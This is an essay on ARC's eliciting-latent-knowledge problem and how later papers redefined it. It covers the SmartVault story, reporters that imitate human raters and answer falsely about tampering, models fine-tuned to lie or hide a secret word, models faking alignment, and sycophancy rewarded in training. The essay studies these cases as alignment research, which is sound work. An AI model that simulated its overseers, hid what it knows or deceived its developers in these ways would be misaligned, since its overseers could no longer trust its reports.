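# Whether loosening the meaning of "eliciting latent knowledge" helped or harmed alignment research

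## The problem as the Alignment Research Center stated it in 2021

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI to report what it knows, including facts that humans cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, posed the problem in December 2021 and set an unusually high standard for a solution, requiring a training method that works no matter how the AI ends up reasoning internally. Machine-learning researchers later used the same name for experiments on existing models, where a method succeeds if it recovers the model's knowledge most of the time. One view is that this looser usage drew people to workable versions of a very hard problem. Another is that it led people to count results as progress on ARC's problem when those results did not address it.

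### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a story about an AI called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The central part of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the current camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of what the camera will record next. People rate these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The SmartVault then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

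Some of those sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so the person rates them from the video alone. A video of the diamond on its pedestal gets a high rating whether the diamond is safe or someone has swapped it for a fake or hung a screen in front of the lens. A strong enough search could find a plan that produces this video even though the diamond is gone. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A sophisticated plan might fool every camera at once, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in a bad position.

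The predictor does hold the missing information, though. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robbery, something in its internal computation must reflect the screen or the fake, and that is the latent knowledge. ARC proposes attaching a reporter, an extra component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" With an honest reporter, people could reject any plan for which the answer is "no", even if they didn't understand how the theft worked.

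### Direct translator and human simulator

Nobody can label the hard cases, so the obvious way to train a reporter is to use easy ones. People would have a weak AI run the vault so that they could follow everything that happens, then train the reporter on the answers they feel sure of and hope it stays honest on harder questions. Christiano and colleagues think this might well work. They reject it as a solution because at least two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly.

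For illustration, the Alignment Research Center assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies that point. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A *direct translator* reads the predictor's variables, finds the points that contain diamond, and picks the human description that fits. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

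Let *z* be the predictor's internal state and *v*(*z*) the actions and video that go with it. The direct translator computes *T*(*z*), and the human simulator computes *H*(*v*(*z*)), where *H* is what humans infer from the actions and video. Humans produce the training labels by looking at the same material, so every label equals *H*(*v*(*z*)). Wherever the humans are right, *T*(*z*) has the same value.

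An invented example shows the difficulty. Its training set has four scenarios and one question, whether the diamond is in the room. A fifth scenario comes up only after training.

| Scenario | Camera footage | Human answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing happens | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
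| 3. The vault traps a robber at the door | Trapped robber, diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. A robber tapes a photograph over the lens, badly, and leaves with the diamond | Photograph with its edges showing | No | No | No |
| 5. A robber feeds the camera a flawless false image and takes the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

Both reporters score four out of four, so gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, has no error left to separate them. The outcome depends instead on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others. More examples of tampering that a human labeller can spot would not help, because scenario 4 is already one. Adding scenario 5 with its human label would make things worse, because the human simulator would then score five out of five and the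 honest reporter only four. A developer therefore cannot tell from a high score on questions with known answers which of the two reporters they have built.

### Builder and breaker

ARC works on this through a game that one researcher can play alone. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor reasons and how the humans label data, and then describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce there. The builder may ask for more detail and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself or is implausible. If the builder can't show either, the strategy fails and the builder needs a new one. Outsiders submitted 197 proposals to a prize contest that ARC ran in early 2022.

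The 2021 report goes through several rounds, each building on the last. After the baseline fails, the builder suggests that the person who operates the vault should supply the labels while trying to fool an observer. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses a human could find. The operator thinks of a few and exploits one that the observer hasn't thought of, so the observer notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer is now penalized in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, who would have checked all hundred weaknesses. That reporter passes training but fails when the vault AI discovers an attack based on transistor physics that no human understands.

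So the builder tries to raise human understanding, with AI assistants that do something like science at high speed. But ARC wants a method that takes only a little more computation than training the same AI with no safeguards, because developers under competitive pressure may otherwise skip it. Gradient descent may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that ends in an explanation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain *why* a protein folds as it does. The second could take much more computation to train. If it does, assistants that stay within ARC's limit leave a gap in human understanding, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible within that limit can go undetected there.

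The builder next proposes searching directly for the change to the human picture of the world that would let people predict the video best. The breaker replies that the best picture for prediction may contain nothing that matches "diamond" or "robber". This problem is called *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the AI's concepts do not correspond to human ones. In a clean mismatch, for example, an AI would think only in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider this unlikely and worry more about messy mismatches, where a model's internal concepts have no short description in human terms. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognise some of the internal structure but fail to recognise much of it. In *ARC's first technical report*, the short post that announced the work, ARC named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's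 as the core difficulty.

After better data fails, the builder tries to influence how the reporter computes its answers. Training would then minimise the error on the questions plus λ*R*, where *R* penalises some suspicious feature of the reporter and λ sets the penalty's weight. *R* could measure complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which sounds more complicated than a direct translator's mapping between two sets of concepts. But the human model has a fixed size, while the mapping may grow with the predictor, so with a large enough predictor the direct translator is penalised more. Penalising computation time works somewhat better, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample to that too, but it is less decisive, and they leave open whether cleverly chosen data could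 make answering honestly take less computation than simulating a human.

### What counts as a failure

A wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker only if it meets three conditions. First, the model has to understand the question, which it clearly does if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case involving the same words. Second, the answer has to be unambiguously wrong, normally about something concrete that a person can easily grasp. Third, the model has to know that the answer is wrong. This is clearest when the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event took place. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a good case for the breaker, but a thief replacing it atom by atom over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there.

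These conditions depend on what it means for a model to "know" something, which Christiano and colleagues do not formally define. They offer informal signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact in question and improves the model's performance because it tracks it. Until someone solves the problem, they leave the final decision about what a model knows to human judgment. The lack of a definition matters little for the 2021 counterexamples, because the reporters in them fail so blatantly. It matters more for an experimenter who wants to claim that a method has recovered what a real model knows, because ARC supplied no test that would settle the claim.

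Together these conditions make up what ARC calls the "narrow" version of ELK, the only version the 2021 report deals with. It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and have a clear right answer. An AI that conceives of the world as shifting physical fields should still answer "yes" when someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If somebody has replaced the chair with a lookalike, the AI should not say that it has been there all along. The AI need not explain concepts that humans lack or decide borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough for safety, since an AI that reliably keeps people alive and free to think gives them time to work out the harder questions themselves. Although the AI has to report only modest things, the problem is difficult because the method has to work so widely.

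### Worst case and average case

*Worst-case ELK* is the problem of finding a strategy that draws out an AI's knowledge "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally", as Christiano and colleagues put it. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. "Worst case" here refers to the predictor on which a method performs most poorly, rather than the input, as it usually does in the theory of algorithms. One plausible counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat a proposed method. Christiano and colleagues admit that nobody expects a real network to reason purely by Bayes net, but they argue that a network could reason that way about at least some things, so they reject any method that fails in that case.

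*Average-case ELK*, or empirical ELK, is the looser problem of finding methods that recover a model's knowledge in most of the cases tested on real models. Success comes in degrees, and a failure lowers the score without ending the inquiry. The "average" is informal. Experimenters choose some models and some datasets, and no one knows the distribution of future AI systems over which a true average would run. A method that reaches 95% accuracy on ten models is therefore not 95% of a worst-case solution. It is evidence about those ten models, and about others to the extent that they resemble them. (In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an account of its later mathematical work, "average case" has a different meaning again, an average over random instances of a network architecture.)

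ARC had two main reasons for choosing the stricter problem. First, it feared that a method that depends on people catching the AI out might work well up to roughly human ability and break down soon afterwards. Experiments on weaker systems might give no warning, and if progress were fast there would be little time to find a replacement. Second, the stricter problem allows faster research, because a researcher can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and can use toy worlds in which it is easy to see what a bad reporter would do. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%, and ARC presented the work as a gamble worth taking at those odds.

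The argument from speed is the weaker of the two. Fast rounds are valuable only if failures on paper resemble failures in practice, and no step in the game checks whether they do.

Some early readers of the 2021 report objected to its worst-case standard. They argued that alignment researchers should rank proposals by how much each one lowers the chance of catastrophe. A method that works in nine likely worlds and fails in one contrived world is very valuable, yet the game eliminates it just as it eliminates a method that never works. A related complaint was that a builder who keeps accommodating speculative dangers ends up with a strange solution, perhaps to avoid a danger that an early experiment would have ruled out.

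Christiano and colleagues partly answered the objection in the report. Even if no worst-case solution exists, searching for one produces a stock of training strategies and a list of the ways each could fail, and people working on real systems can use both. This shows how worst-case work can lower risk, but it doesn't help a developer who must choose between two imperfect methods, and for that developer the objection seems right. The objection is weaker against a research programme, because ranking methods by the risk they remove requires probabilities for how future AI systems will reason, and in 2021 nobody had good ones.

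### The practical side of the 2021 report

ARC left room for experiments. Near the start of the report, Christiano and colleagues wrote that even some of the simplest approaches had not been studied thoroughly, and that these would probably be part of any practical attempt at alignment at the time. They described a win for the builder as a strategy that appears to work on paper and is then ready for testing. They also took seriously the possibility that the baseline would be good enough, so that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, even in very capable systems.

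In an appendix, ARC describes what it would do if someone handed it a powerful AI with almost no time to prepare. It would train many reporters, with different penalties and sources of data, and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and badly afterwards has most likely gone wrong by simulating a human, so an alarm that a human would not have raised should be believed even if all the other reporters disagree. This argument fails if anyone trains the reporters to sound alarming, or simply to differ from one another. ARC would also gather a small amount of extremely careful data, and use techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, to help the labellers understand more.

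The breaker had already found counterexamples to most of these methods earlier in the same document. Christiano and colleagues still thought it plausible that the combination would handle ontology mismatch in practice, though they expected it to fail for large models that run their own optimisation inside the network. This is average-case reasoning, which combines several flawed methods and makes a rough estimate of when the combination will fail.

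They drew the same distinction when they compared their work with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a network by examining its internal computations. They considered the two approaches extremely close in substance and thought the more important difference was in method. They wanted a solution that would work for any predictor, while interpretability researchers studied how existing networks store knowledge and tried to scale up from there. The distinction between the strict problem and the empirical one was therefore in print from the beginning, but the terminology did not always reflect it. One heading in the 2021 report uses the term "worst-case ELK", but the appendix on the hurried, imperfect version is titled "How we'd approach ELK in practice", with no qualifier to mark the weaker standard of success.

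## What later papers mean by the term and what they claim

The loose name would have done obvious harm if researchers had tested methods on existing models and then claimed progress on ARC's worst-case problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes a mild complaint of this kind, that the field has had no precise framework for identifying what its research should aim at. The stronger charge, that empirical papers present easy results as worst-case progress, is a reconstruction. Eight papers from 2023 to 2026 that use the term, and one project page, allow a rough check of that charge. The set is small and hand-picked, so counts from it can't be generalized to the whole field.

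### From an honest reporter to a pattern in activations

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, runs a project called "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". On its undated project page, the group credits Paul Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem and explains that nobody has "surefire ways" to understand what trained models believe, so people can't be sure of recovering knowledge that a model has and they lack. This demand for certainty is close to ARC's own standard. The group then says it is building on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method that uses no labels to look for a truth-like direction in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. Success on existing models could not provide that certainty, and EleutherAI does not indicate that its standard has changed.

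Mallen and Belrose (2023), two researchers from the same group, define ELK in the looser sense in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They write that ELK "aims to find patterns in a capable neural network's activations" that robustly track the truth even when the network's output is false. They present their work as an extension of ARC's approach. Their main tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether a statement is true.

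In ARC's terms, a probe is a very small reporter. Training a reporter on questions people can answer, and hoping it stays accurate on questions they can't, is ARC's baseline strategy, which the breaker in its report defeated in the first round. Mallen and Belrose are therefore studying a problem closer to the one in the 2021 report than their definition suggests. But they drop ARC's requirement that the method work whatever internal structure training produces in the model. They say "robustly" instead, which could mean anything from working on a dozen datasets to working on every possible network.

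The omission changes how they treat bad cases. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Before running the experiments, they wrote down several hypotheses about what would happen to the correct answers inside the model. One was that the answers would stay readable in every context. Another was that they would disappear whenever Bob was present, which would be "bad news for ELK" because a probe would have nothing to read. In ARC's game, a plausible description of such a model would have been enough to defeat the method, but Mallen and Belrose ran the experiment to find out which kind of model they had.

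They claim that all six of their probing methods are useful for ELK, and that the results show promise for getting reliable knowledge from capable but untrusted models. Both claims are reasonable under their definition. They also concede that researchers have no agreed measure of how hard a question is, which weakens any test of whether probes generalise from easy questions to hard ones. They argue that a method can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than other sources, provided it makes different mistakes. ARC reasoned similarly about its hurried plan to train many reporters at once.

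Mallen and Belrose suggest that ELK might even deal with an AI that pretends to be aligned during training, a failure they call speculative. The term is easier to misread here. It has to mean a full solution, because a probe that works on models with a quirk about Bob gives little evidence about a model that is trying to deceive its developers.

Later papers adopted the activation-based definition and moved further from ARC's. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its account of ELK from Mallen and Belrose. It cites the 2021 report only for the wider field of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. ARC had posed ELK as a problem, but the paper describes it as one approach within that field, which looks for activation patterns corresponding to the truth.

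Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple true and false statements about ordinary subjects such as cities and chemical elements, then tested them on negated statements, compound statements and question answering. On negated statements, the probes did not beat chance on any of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, but they beat it on all six in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The researchers also used a probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe approved. They conclude that probes "may offer a promising approach for ELK".

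Bao and colleagues withdraw much of this many pages later, in their limitations section. Language models learn largely by imitating human text, so the probes may be tracking the overlap between widely held human beliefs and objective truth. They wonder how well such probes would work on an AI more intelligent than people. A probe that tracks human belief is what ARC calls a human simulator, and the paper's data cannot rule this out, because human belief and truth agree on nearly every fact it used.

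*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) does not cite ARC's report. It credits the definition of ELK to the 2022 paper that introduced CCS, and applies the idea to a model that classifies videos. The experiment uses two ten-second bowling clips, one of a strike and one of a ball rolling into the gutter. The model correctly labels both "bowling", but its activations differ between the clips, and the difference grows through the later layers. Chereddy interprets this as a hidden representation of success and failure.

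The classifier has no label for a strike, so its output could not have mentioned one, and nothing in this experiment is false or misleading. Chereddy admits that the finding rests on a single pair of clips and might depend on details such as background texture. That limitation is serious because any two different videos will produce different activations. Chereddy still treats the result as an existence proof of "hidden cognition". ARC's term now covers any information inside a model that its output happens to leave out.

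### A method that needs the answer first

The redefinition goes furthest in *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a three-stage method for bringing out knowledge that a language model fails to express. *MechELK* wrongly credits Mallen and Belrose's paper with formally introducing the ELK problem and proposing CCS. ARC posed the problem in 2021 and Collin Burns and colleagues published CCS in 2022, but *MechELK*'s reference list contains neither work.

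Park and colleagues define latent knowledge mathematically. Take a question with correct answer *y*\* and several wrong ones. For each candidate *y*, let *h*(*y*) be the model's activations at some layer when it reads the question followed by that candidate. The model has latent knowledge of *y*\* if it normally gives a different answer and if, at some layer, there is a linear function φ for which

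φ(*h*(*y*\*)) > φ(*h*(*y*)) for every wrong answer *y*.

A linear function here is a weighted sum of the activations, and one that satisfies the inequality nearly always exists. Four candidate answers give four points in a space of, say, 4,096 dimensions. Some weighted sum ranks the correct answer's point first unless that point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, which practically never happens in so many dimensions. By this definition, a model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong will almost always have latent knowledge of the right answer. The inequality is just as easy to satisfy for each of the wrong answers. The definition would begin to be meaningful if the same φ had to work across many questions, but Park and colleagues do not require that.

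Their method has a related defect. The "Locate" stage compares activations for the correct answer with activations for the wrong ones and picks out the internal features that differ most. The "Verify" stage nudges each feature up and down by a small amount ε. It then computes

[*P*(*y*\* with the feature up) − *P*(*y*\* with the feature down)] / 2ε,

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and keeps the features for which this number is high enough. The "Elicit" stage strengthens those features and reads off the model's new answer. Park and colleagues then score the method by how often that answer is *y*\*.

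So the first two stages need *y*\* as an input. If a user supplied a false answer, the same search would look for features that make that answer more likely. The method cannot start when nobody knows the answer, which is the case ARC cared about. The reported accuracy of 84.7% therefore measures how well the method can steer a model towards an answer supplied in advance. The reported figures also don't quite match. Park and colleagues give CCS an average of 78.5%, but its six scores in their main results average 74.0%, and the six for MechELK average 83.4%.

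Park and colleagues call the method a promising tool for overseeing advanced AI and for detecting models that only pretend to be aligned. They discuss several technical failures, such as knowledge spread over many layers, but never mention questions without known answers. This is the clearest case of someone using ARC's term while addressing almost none of ARC's problem. It is weaker evidence that the loose name caused the confusion, because Park and colleagues also attribute CCS to the wrong paper and might have misread a precisely named problem too.

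### Hidden words and withheld answers

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that keep a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, they trained 20 versions of a language model to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one English noun but never says it, and refuses to confirm even a correct guess. The noun does not appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

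Despite their paper's title, Cywiński and colleagues never define ELK. They cite the 2021 report once, as a source of proposed approaches that still need testing, and elsewhere write of "hidden" or "secret" knowledge. They counted a method as successful on a model if it found the word in at least one of ten attempts. Asking directly never worked. The logit lens, which reads likely output words from an intermediate layer of the model, worked on 35% of the models with one guess per attempt and 75% with five. A second language model that saw only the hints found the word for 95% of the models.

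That last number shows how far the task is from ARC's. In the SmartVault story, the person watching the video cannot work out what happened to the diamond. Here an outsider can usually work out the secret from what the model has already written. Cywiński and colleagues take the high score as a sign that the task is simple, and doubt that guessing from hints would reveal something more complicated, such as a hidden objective. They call the setting a proof of concept and note that no method came close to perfect accuracy. They overstate their results when they say interpretability methods "can reliably extract the secret word", since the score was 35%, but that claim is about their own 20 models and not about the worst case.

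An overlapping team then called the task "secret elicitation" in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Similar work still uses the older name. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) define ELK as extracting information from a model that is misaligned and knows more than its overseer. Their definition adds misalignment to the original problem, in which ARC's human simulator gives false answers because its training rewarded them and need not be hiding anything on purpose. They also state that the test model they built does not establish universal robustness.

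### Two papers that return to ARC's wording

Not every later paper has lost the strict version. Friedl and colleagues quote ARC's definition, including the part about how learning shapes the AI's mind, and try to make it mathematically exact. They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables and arrows with separate nodes for an agent's decisions and goals. One diagram represents the world. A second, which they call *M*ᴬ, represents the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer *y* to a question about the variable *Y* is honest if no other value seems more probable to the agent given what it observes:

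*P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y*′ | observations) for every alternative *y*′,

where *P*ᴬ is probability according to *M*ᴬ. An honest answer can therefore be false, if the agent is mistaken. To solve ELK, developers need a training strategy that produces a capable agent which answers honestly, even about things the developers cannot observe.

Friedl and colleagues apply the choice between ARC's two reporters to an AI that checks computer code, which may learn to predict the engineers' verdicts instead of whether the code is correct. They then prove more generally that a training strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator if the strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training, and if the evaluator errs anywhere outside the training cases. If the evaluator makes errors during training that an agent can learn to predict, every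 fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues turn ARC's central counterexample into a theorem, but their title claims more than they prove. The proof covers only strategies that judge an agent by its behaviour. ARC also considered penalties on *how* a reporter computes its answers, and a strategy of that sort might distinguish between two agents that behave alike. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and they acknowledge that they set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables.

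Two months later, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) restated ARC's contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator to motivate a new training method. In each training prompt, the developer tells the model how good the evaluator of its answer is. After training, the developer tells the model that the evaluator is ideal. If the model has learned what evaluators of different quality reward, it may produce better answers than any rewarded in training.

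Harris and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model scored 64.8% on even-handedness, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before training on slanted text. In the second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting one, where *s* was a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that the prompt described as the evaluator's suggestibility. When *s* was above 1, flattery was rewarded more than accuracy. When the prompt later set suggestibility to zero, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, against 47.9% for a model trained without the labels. Of the nine training runs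 behind that 21.6% average, six learned the intended behaviour and three remained sycophantic.

These results are only loosely relevant to the problem that motivates them. ARC restricted itself to questions with a clear right answer, and whether an article is even-handed is usually a matter of judgment. One-digit sums have clear answers, but anyone can check them. A strict human evaluator would get every sum right, so a model that simulates one can't be distinguished from a model that reports its latent knowledge. ARC's breaker raised the same objection in 2021 with a reporter that imitates a more thorough human.

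Harris and colleagues call both experiments small proofs of concept and list their limits, including simple tasks, synthetic data and automated graders, but they don't mention that the tests leave out the cases in which ARC's two reporters would disagree. They also write that recent evidence "suggests this gap is empirical rather than purely theoretical", meaning the gap between what a model represents and what it says. ARC had already assumed that the gap exists. It doubted that anyone could find a training method sure to close it, and evidence that the gap exists doesn't address that doubt.

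### Which of ARC's conditions survive

Comparing the papers on the six conditions below gives a clearer picture than the definitions alone. Five are familiar from ARC's report. ARC wanted a way to train a reporter that is honest on questions humans cannot check. The method had to work however the model reasons, cope with ontology mismatch and add little overhead. The sixth condition comes from the SmartVault's search through many plans. If people reject every plan the reporter flags, the search will tend to find plans the reporter is wrong about, so the reporter has to stay honest while a powerful process optimises against it.

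In the table, "aim only" means the researchers include the condition in the problem they describe but test only questions with known answers. "Met" in the cost column means the method uses few resources, whether or not anyone required this. The table leaves out Finke and colleagues, who built a model for testing elicitation methods but did not propose a method of their own.

| Work | Training method, not a readout | Questions humans cannot check | No assumption about how the model thinks | Ontology mismatch | Survives optimisation against it | Small added cost |
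|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and Belrose | Dropped | Aim only | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Met |
| Cywiński and colleagues (May 2025) | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Met |
| Bao and colleagues | Dropped | Aim only | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Met |
| Chereddy | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Park and colleagues | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Unclear |
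| Friedl and colleagues | Kept | Kept | Partly | Dropped openly | Implied | Dropped |
| Harris and colleagues | Kept | Aim only | Dropped | Dropped | Partly | Met |

Some of these entries involve judgment. Friedl and colleagues get "partly" in the third column because they allow for any capable agent but assume that its beliefs form a causal diagram. They get "implied" in the fifth column because they require honesty under every change in the environment, which would include changes that an optimiser seeks out. Harris and colleagues get "partly" in the fifth column because reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, pushed their model to exploit a flawed evaluator. Mallen and Belrose trained models to answer wrongly, and Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hide a word, but neither group trained a model to fool the probe or the logit lens.

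Dropping a condition is not a fault in itself. Experimenters can test only a finite number of models, so they can't show that a method works however a model thinks. They also can't score answers to questions that nobody can check. "Aim only" is close to the best an experiment can do in that column, and a good experimenter would imitate the missing condition by withholding answers from the method and using them only for scoring. Mallen and Belrose did this with their harder questions. MechELK does not meet this standard, because its method uses the answers.

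None of the seven works in the table addresses ontology mismatch, which ARC named as the core difficulty in 2021. Their tests use facts, words and sums for which people and models have much the same concepts. Experimenters could instead look for models whose concepts fit human ones badly, even if such tests would be hard to design. Friedl and colleagues are the only ones in the table who state this omission as a limit on their definition of ELK.

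### Three different faults

The charge against empirical work runs together three faults, and these papers commit them at very different rates.

None of the eight papers states outright that its method makes progress on the worst-case problem. Mallen and Belrose, who call their probes useful for ELK, and Bao and colleagues, who call probes promising for it, come closest. But both groups had already defined ELK as a search for patterns in activations, so their statements amount to claims of worst-case progress only if the reader substitutes ARC's definition.

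A subtler fault is to present the worst-case problem as the motivation without saying that the test is easier. Harris and colleagues do this in part, since they admit that their experiments are small but don't explain how they differ from ARC's hard case. EleutherAI's project page is a plainer example. Cywiński and colleagues avoid the fault by stressing how simple their setting is.

The third fault, silent redefinition, is the most common. Four papers, by Mallen and Belrose, Bao and colleagues, Chereddy, and Park and colleagues, redefine the problem as finding knowledge in activations without telling readers that ARC had asked for something else. A stricter standard raises the count to six. Seven of the eight papers are empirical, six of those describe what ELK is, and all six leave out the requirement that a method work however the model thinks.

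So the charge is wrong as stated, but something close to it is true. These researchers mostly made claims that their evidence could support, but the problem they were studying had changed while keeping the same name. Friedl and colleagues, who know the strict definition well, still describe the probing work of Mallen and Belrose as an attack on one aspect of the ELK problem. That seems fair, because Mallen and Belrose kept the aim of reaching questions that people cannot verify, but it is hard to extend the same description to MechELK.

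The four papers show how the original standard can be lost through citation. Mallen and Belrose cite ARC for the problem. Bao and colleagues cite Mallen and Belrose for the definition and ARC only for the surrounding field. Park and colleagues credit Mallen and Belrose with the problem itself. Later papers don't always continue this pattern, since Friedl and colleagues and Harris and colleagues went back to ARC's report after all of these had appeared. But an unstated change of definition is harder to catch than a false claim, because each sentence can be true under the paper's own definition and a reader has to compare two definitions to see the difference. Readers who follow MechELK's references will not find the 2021 definition to compare with its own.

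## How a measurable version of the problem attracts researchers

Once researchers stopped requiring a method to work regardless of how a model works internally, they could run experiments and compare scores. One view is that dropping this requirement was worthwhile because it let experimentalists work on a problem where they had been able to do very little. Nobody seems to have argued this view in full. Collin Burns, the lead author of the 2022 paper that introduced CCS, explained why he preferred to study the problem empirically, and a group that followed him briefly described its motives. The further claim that the name "ELK" itself attracted researchers is an inference.

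### What an experimenter needs

Suppose a doctoral student who trains language models reads ARC's 2021 report and wants to help. The student can propose a training strategy and look for a counterexample, but has no dataset to download, no earlier result to beat and no metric for measuring progress. The student's main skill, getting experiments to work, is of little use until some strategy has withstood the search for counterexamples on paper.

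The average-case version supplies the missing dataset, baseline and score. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) sets the task of answering yes-no questions from a model's activations without using any labels. Collections of such questions with known answers already existed, so the student has a dataset. The obvious baseline is to ask the model directly, and the score is the share of questions the method answers correctly. The student can reproduce the published result, change one part of the method and see whether accuracy rises, without anyone at ARC having to judge the idea.

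A probe that sorts true sentences from false ones could look like a minor interpretability exercise. If researchers call this work ELK, a newcomer learns at once that it bears on whether people can trust an AI that knows more than they do. More people join, they produce better methods, and some of them move on to the harder problem. The last step is the most speculative, because researchers who are doing well on the measurable version have little reason to leave it.

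### Burns's reasons for a "non-worst-case" view

In a post that accompanied the paper, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, Burns (2022) imagines a future model, GPT-n, that predicts news articles so well that it must have a superhuman picture of the world. Nobody knows how to find out what such a model believes. Training it on human ratings would not be enough, because the raters can't assess complicated claims. Burns considers this problem similar to ELK in many ways but is happy to take a "non-worst-case" empirical perspective on it. He also assumes that the model does not actively try to hide its internal representations, which a worst-case method could not assume.

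He worried that much theoretical alignment work was "either ungrounded or intractable", and that much empirical work missed the core challenge because its methods wouldn't scale to superhuman models. He therefore wanted experiments on existing models that would also be informative about stronger ones, not just an easier problem. He thought methods without human labels were a reasonable bet because they don't depend on whether people can answer the question.

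Burns had three reasons to expect these methods to find something. A model that has just read accurate text should predict that the text will stay accurate, so tracking accuracy is useful. Networks often store useful features simply, as directions in activation space. Truth is also logically consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true, and Burns thinks very few other features in a model have this kind of structure.

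All of these are facts, or guesses, about what gradient descent happens to produce. Christiano and colleagues rejected extra cameras as a way to protect the SmartVault's diamond partly because such a defence would be "at best an empirical contingency". Burns thinks that using the "incidental empirical properties" of deep learning will be very helpful and may be necessary. The two sides therefore disagree about which mistake would be worse. Worst-case researchers will have spent years guarding against networks that nobody ever trains if the convenient structure persists in stronger models, but if it disappears, the experimenters' methods will fail when people most need them.

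In 2022, Burns also thought researchers were held back by a lack of good ways to evaluate whether a method recovers superhuman knowledge or detects a model that is deliberately deceiving people. Researchers had a dataset, baseline and score for questions that people could already answer, but on the questions that made ELK important, experimenters were not much better off than theorists.

An alignment researcher who later reviewed the paper still thought the trade worthwhile. The reviewer considered worst-case ELK very hard and doubted that language models contain a single direction for truth. But simple directions can track the truth more or less closely, and the reviewer thought only experiments could show how closely, which made average-case ELK worth studying. The reviewer also credited Burns with doing the experiments when others, including the reviewer, were sceptical, and became more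 willing to see people try simple methods even when they look doomed, partly because the way a method fails can be informative. This is fairly good evidence that a measurable result can change what researchers think is worth attempting, although it comes from one person who already worked in the field.

### Cooperation without an agreed definition

Sociologists of science use the term *boundary object* for something that different groups use together while understanding it differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989, in a study of a natural history museum at the University of California, Berkeley. Professional zoologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators all contributed to the museum in its early decades, for very different reasons. They could work together without agreeing on what the museum was for, because things like specimens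 and maps of California were flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, yet stable enough for every group to recognise.

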